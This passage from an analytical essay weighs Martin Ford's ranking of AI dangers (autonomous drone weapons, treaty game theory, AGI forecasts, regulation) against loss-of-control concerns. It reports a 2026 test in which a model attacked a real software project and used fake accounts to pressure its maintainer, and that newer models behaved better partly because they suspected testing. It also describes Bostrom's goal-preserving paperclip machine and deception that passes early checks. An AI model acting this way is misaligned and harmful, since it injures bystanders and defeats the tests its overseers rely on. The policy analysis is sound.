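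Picking one of a few hundred politicians out of a crowd is easier in one respect than Clearview's task, because the software compares each face with a few hundred vectors instead of billions. A false match would embarrass a police force, but a terrorist may not care about killing the wrong person. This is why Ford says such weapons, which need the capabilities of a good phone camera and a cheap drone, can be "no more intelligent than an iPhone."

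Autonomy matters most because it lets one person use far more drones. A thousand remotely piloted drones need about a thousand pilots, while one person could launch a thousand that find their own targets. Russell has suggested, according to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, that one person could kill many thousands of people this way, which would make small drones a potential weapon of mass destruction. The US military flew an unarmed swarm of more than 100 drones in 2016. An attacker would still have to build or buy the drones, get enough of them near the target and avoid nets, jamming and closed doors. Nobody has yet carried out an attack like the one in the film.

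### Why the big powers won't sign

Ford supports a UN ban on autonomous weapons but thinks their development is close to certain. He told FUTURES Podcast that the United States, Russia and China have all refused a ban because each is afraid that an adversary would cheat. His reason works as a game between two countries, A and B, which have both signed. Each can keep the ban or build the weapons in secret. The numbers show how much each country values the result, with A's first:

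| | B keeps the ban | B builds in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds in secret | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both keep the ban. If A thinks B will keep it with probability q, keeping the ban is worth 4q + (1 − q) to A, and building the weapons is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Keeping the ban is better only when q is more than one half. Two governments that both prefer a world without these weapons can therefore end up building them out of distrust. Inspections could solve this by raising q.

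Inspectors might not be enough if a country wants the advantage for itself. If the 3 becomes a 5, so that being the only one with the weapons is the best result, A does better by building them no matter what B does. A treaty would then need penalties as well as inspectors. Ford talks about fear, but a government that wanted the advantage would also say it was afraid of cheats. He adds to the temptation himself when he says that the West must not fall behind China in AI and mentions the technology's military uses. Clegg's review describes a related dilemma in the book, that American AI workers may refuse projects they object to and leave the country behind. Ford noted in 2018 that more than 160 companies and 2,400 researchers had pledged never to develop autonomous weapons.

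The ban on chemical weapons shows that fear of cheating doesn't always prevent a treaty. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining, and Britain blamed Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The treaty survived, partly because inspectors can visit factories and count shells, and partly because gas is of limited use against soldiers with protective equipment. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because they are harder to inspect and generals have good reasons to want them. The only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be its software, which an army could change the day after an inspection.

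The war in Ukraine has provided one of those reasons. Both sides use cheap drones in enormous numbers, mostly with human pilots, and both jam the radio signals that connect pilot and drone. Some drones therefore carry software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and flies the last stretch alone. A person has still approved the attack, so these are not fully autonomous weapons, but letting the software choose the target as well is a much smaller step than it was in 2017. Ford expected distrust between major countries to push them toward autonomy, and in Ukraine much of the pressure has come from jamming. Jamming doesn't always lead to more autonomy, since both armies also fly drones on long fiber-optic cables, which can't be jammed and keep the pilot in control.

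The UN talks have moved slowly. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since the mid-2010s under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, so Ford slightly oversimplifies when he describes three countries as simply refusing. In late 2025 more than 150 countries backed a UN resolution urging progress toward an agreement, while the United States and Russia voted against it. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026, but as of December 2026 no treaty bans these weapons.

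Supporters could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention, as other governments did with antipersonnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

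## Why Ford ranks these dangers above superintelligence

In all the dangers described so far, people use AI to do harm or sell a system that does it. Ford also considers the possibility that people will build a machine they can't control, but he ranks it last. He gave his reasons on FUTURES Podcast in 2021, and they form an argument in five steps:

1. People could lose control of AI only once it thinks at least as well as they do, so AGI has to come first.
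2. AGI is decades away at a minimum, and perhaps 50 or 100 years.
3. Job losses, weapons, security threats and biased decisions are already here or will matter within a couple of years.
4. Too much concern about the distant danger distracts people from these.
5. Specialists should therefore work on superintelligence, while the public concentrates on the rest.

Ford calls the fear of losing control "a legitimate concern." He accepts that a vastly smarter machine might harm people in ways nobody foresaw, even without ill will, and he is glad that Nick Bostrom and others are studying the problem. He ranks dangers such as biased hiring programs higher because they are already here and those programs are already rejecting people, though he doesn't claim that they are worse than a machine nobody can stop.

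Ford held this view before he had the forecasts to support it. In Roland Berger's *The rise of artificial intelligence and the idea of singularity* (2018), published when he had barely begun interviewing researchers for *Architects of Intelligence*, he said he didn't spend much time worrying about the singularity. The term refers to a hypothetical period of incomprehensibly fast technological change, which people usually associate with superintelligence. Ford described jobs, privacy, weapons and hacking as real concerns.

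### What losing control would mean

Bostrom explained the danger to Ford in 2018. People can misuse any technology, but a very capable AI could also, as he put it, misuse itself. This could happen if its builders gave it a goal that differs from what they want. In his best-known example, an AI runs a paperclip factory. Each improvement to the AI produces more paperclips, which pleases the owner, until the AI is clever enough to see that it could make far more by taking control away from humans. It doesn't have to hate anyone or become conscious to do this. Researchers call the task of preventing this the alignment problem.

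Ford asked why such a machine wouldn't just change its goal, as people often do. Bostrom answered that it would judge the change by the goal it already had. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can predict that a version of itself with some other goal would make fewer of them, so it has a reason to keep its goal. He conceded that a machine at roughly the human level might still scramble its own goals by accident. Ford also wondered whose values the machine should follow, since cultures disagree. Bostrom replied that there is no point in arguing about that until engineers can make a machine follow anybody's values.

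When Ford put the first step of his argument to Bostrom, Bostrom agreed that the risks he worries about all depend on AGI and then superintelligence, and that narrow AI's risks are significant but not existential.

### How far away is AGI?

For the second step, Ford could draw on his own small survey, which asked all 23 of his interviewees for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. Five declined, and the other 18 gave years from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099. Ray Kurzweil, a futurist then at Google, gave the earliest year, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest. They were the only two who let Ford publish their guesses under their names. Ford concluded that the group as a whole thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away, and perhaps 100 or more.

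The answers varied widely around the mean. Four of the 18 answered 2040 or earlier, so each thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2040. Even if the other 14 gave it no chance by then, the group's average probability would be at least 4/18 × 50%, or about 11%. That is a high probability for an event that might end human control of the future. Ford himself described the group as pessimistic about AGI and noted that most other surveys had produced dates between 2040 and 2050.

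Ford expected a long wait for AGI partly because he believed the gains from scaling were running out. Yet he thought the slowdown might help produce the innovations AGI needed, because researchers would have to look for new ideas instead of relying on bigger networks. His account therefore left the date more open than "50 or 100 years" suggests.

Forecasts from 2026 put AGI much earlier. In October, the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and one of Ford's interviewees, expects AGI within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that his co-founder Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute published more cautious results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a poll of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good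 record of predicting events).

| Forecaster | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's 18 interviewees | 2018 | Human-level AI, at least 50% likely | Mean 2099 |
| Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | Median 2047 |
| Hassabis | Autumn 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
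| Legg | Autumn 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

These people are not all forecasting the same thing. An AI that could do nearly everything an ordinary person can do at a desk, but did worse than the best tax lawyers, would meet Legg's milestone but not the institute's. The institute also asked its panel to assume that its milestone comes this century, which makes the dates earlier by excluding the possibility that it comes later or never. Hassabis and Legg see models that outsiders don't, but they also run a company that hopes to build AGI. Legg, at least, hasn't moved his date to suit the current excitement, since in 2011 he already gave his milestone even odds of arriving by 2028.

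Even the panel's medians are about half a century earlier than the mean Ford collected. "Decades" may still prove right, but "maybe 100 years" now looks very unlikely, and a public that plans on it could be badly unprepared.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Ford offered no evidence on the podcast that superintelligence distracts people from other dangers, but the idea sounds plausible because attention is limited. Bostrom made a similar point to him, imagining that humanity has a supply of "concern chips" to spread over threats to civilization. He thought people were not very sophisticated about where they put the chips.

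Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments, with plans registered in advance, on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. If Ford were right, the headlines about catastrophe should have made people worry less about harms like bias. Those headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

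This is good evidence against Ford's fourth step as he stated it, because he was talking about the public. It is weaker evidence about governments, which have to divide limited legislative time and research budgets, whereas a person answering a survey can worry about two things at once. A few headlines also can't show the effect of years of news coverage.

Institutions sometimes drop one near-term danger to concentrate on another. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ford might have feared this neglect of bias, but the institute turned mostly to cyberattacks, weapons and crime, which he also wants governments to take seriously.

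### The case for starting early

A danger that is decades away may still need work today if that work takes decades. Ford acknowledged this in a 2022 interview on the ModernCTO Podcast, *Confronting the Jobless Future with Martin Ford*, where he explained that people have to learn how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one, because afterward it may be too late.

Suppose that learning to control superintelligence takes 30 years. Researchers who started in 2018 would finish in 2048, too late for four of the 18 dates Ford collected. If they waited until 2038, they would finish in 2068, and by then seven of the dates would have arrived. The delay looks reasonable to someone who considers only the mean of 2099. But a researcher in 2018 had little way of knowing that the most capable systems of 2026 would grow out of programs that predict text, so some of what people learned about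 other designs may never be useful.

Ford allows for early work by specialists, and in 2018 Bostrom saw little need for politicians to get involved. When Ford asked whether presidential candidates should be discussing superintelligence, Bostrom said "Not really." He thought it wasn't yet clear what governments could usefully do, and he feared that premature talk of an arms race would drown out the people calling for caution. He would involve governments once there was something concrete to ask of them. Governments can now test models for dangerous abilities and require companies to report accidents, so there is plenty to ask for even if AGI is still 25 years away.

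Ford and Bostrom differ mainly over publicity. Bostrom recalled that while he was writing his 2014 book, people dismissed the subject as science fiction. He wasn't sure that as much talent would have entered the field if nobody had raised its profile. If he is right, the specialists Ford wants would be hard to recruit without public attention, because many of them first heard about the problem as members of the public.

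### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the strongest current case for Ford's ranking. It is by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also questioned the effect of election deepfakes. Their argument doesn't depend on AGI being far away. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and then workers, managers and laws have to adapt.

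Ford gave an example of such a delay on the ModernCTO Podcast. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one central engine through pulleys. When electricity came, owners put a big electric motor where the engine had been. It took them a long time to realize that each machine could have its own motor.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that intelligence alone gives a machine power. The machine also needs access to money, equipment and authority, which people can refuse to grant. They argue that before a company lets an AI run anything important, it will have tried the AI on less important work, where one that carried out instructions in disastrous ways would quickly fail. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep control of their AI. Waymo built a good safety record and expanded, while Uber and Cruise had serious accidents and gave up their robotaxi programs. Their argument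 supports making society more resilient, for example by securing networks, which helps against criminals today and would also help against a harmful AI.

Bostrom's paperclip machine is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it would pass the early tests, running the factory well for as long as it was too weak to do anything else. They regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can look for before and after release. Whether that is enough depends on how good the tests are.

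Their argument also makes Ford's jobs forecast less urgent. He predicts that tens of millions of jobs will disappear, but if businesses need decades to reorganize around AI, office workers have decades too. If he relies on slow adoption to delay a machine takeover, he has to apply it to jobs as well. The argument does less to weaken his warnings about hackers and forgers, because criminals can start using AI without waiting for an organization to approve and buy it.

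### When a test attacked a real project

An incident in July 2026 fits neither half of Ford's division. The UK AI Security Institute was running a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says no harm resulted.

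Its researchers then replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so that suspicion may explain some of their better behavior.

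The harm here would have been an ordinary cyberattack, one of Ford's near-term dangers. The cause was closer to what Bostrom warns about, because no criminal chose the victim and the researchers hadn't meant to involve an outsider. But people could still switch the model off, and it wasn't a superintelligence trying to escape. Ford's first step still holds for a loss of control that nobody can reverse, but a smaller, temporary loss doesn't require a machine that outthinks humanity, only one that can act on the internet and someone who lets it do so.

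The incident also weakens the idea that companies will safely discover bad behavior on minor tasks, because it happened during testing. It also makes the split between specialists and the public harder to defend, because a volunteer who maintains free software has an immediate interest in alignment research, regardless of what happens in 2099.

### A regulator for uses of AI

Ford's proposed remedy follows from his ranking. He told FUTURES Podcast that governments need an AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States, or the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft. The agency would regulate applications in areas where AI can do obvious damage, such as hiring or criminal justice, and leave research alone. Ford would like global standards but expects regulation to start with individual countries. He also told Future of Business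 and Tech that overregulation or a public backlash would be "really unfortunate," because he expects AI to help with problems like climate change.

Regulating uses made sense when each system had only one, because an inspector could test a résumé program on résumés. A general-purpose model may both sort résumés and write code, so an agency that looked only at uses would keep finding the same flaw in thousands of products. Such an agency might also have been unable to act on the July incident, since nobody had deployed the model in a business. Even the FDA restricts some research, because a company generally needs its permission before testing a new drug on people.

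The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, combines Ford's approach of regulating uses of AI with rules for the models themselves. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for risky ones, including hiring and policing. Since August 2025, it has also put duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, whatever customers do with them. Makers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks.

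The Act is partly consistent with Ford's view on research. It exempts models built solely for science and most testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It also excludes military uses, so it does nothing about autonomous weapons. But it addresses both biased hiring and loss of control, which is some evidence that lawmakers don't have to choose between them.

### What Ford has said since

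Ford was already less certain in 2022 than he had been the year before. Early in his conversation with the ModernCTO Podcast, he said AGI was at least about 50 years away. Later he said "50 years, maybe, at a minimum," and added, "Maybe 20 years." He still thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 was very unlikely, but he said that because brilliant people disagreed so widely, "we need to be prepared for any possibility." That is hard to reconcile with advice that the public should leave one of those possibilities to specialists.

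By August 2026 Ford was reporting much shorter forecasts. He wrote in *In These Times* that many top experts think the industry might achieve AGI within roughly five years, and that many in the field already expect superintelligence soon after. He mentions these forecasts to explain why technology companies are spending so heavily and competing so hard for researchers, but his subject is still jobs. Jobs are also the subject of *Początek końca kapitalizmu* (2026), a Polish article in *Puls Biznesu* in which he repeats his old warning about lost customers and says this could be the beginning of the end of capitalism.

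These statements don't show that Ford has changed his own date for AGI or his ranking of the dangers. He reports that experts expect AGI in five years, but doesn't say he agrees. If he comes to agree, the second step of his argument fails, and he will need another reason for telling the public to focus on other dangers. He could say that those harms are certain while harm from superintelligence is speculative, or adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will keep control of AI however clever it becomes.

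Ford's latest position on jobs may make this ranking harder to defend. In 2022 he expected AI to take over a lot of work long before AGI arrived, but in his August 2026 interview he tied most job losses to models that can learn at work. Learning a new job by doing it is one of the main things people can do that current AI does poorly, and a machine that managed it would be much closer to AGI. Job losses, the danger Ford has written about most, could then arrive at about the same time as superintelligence, which he ranks last.
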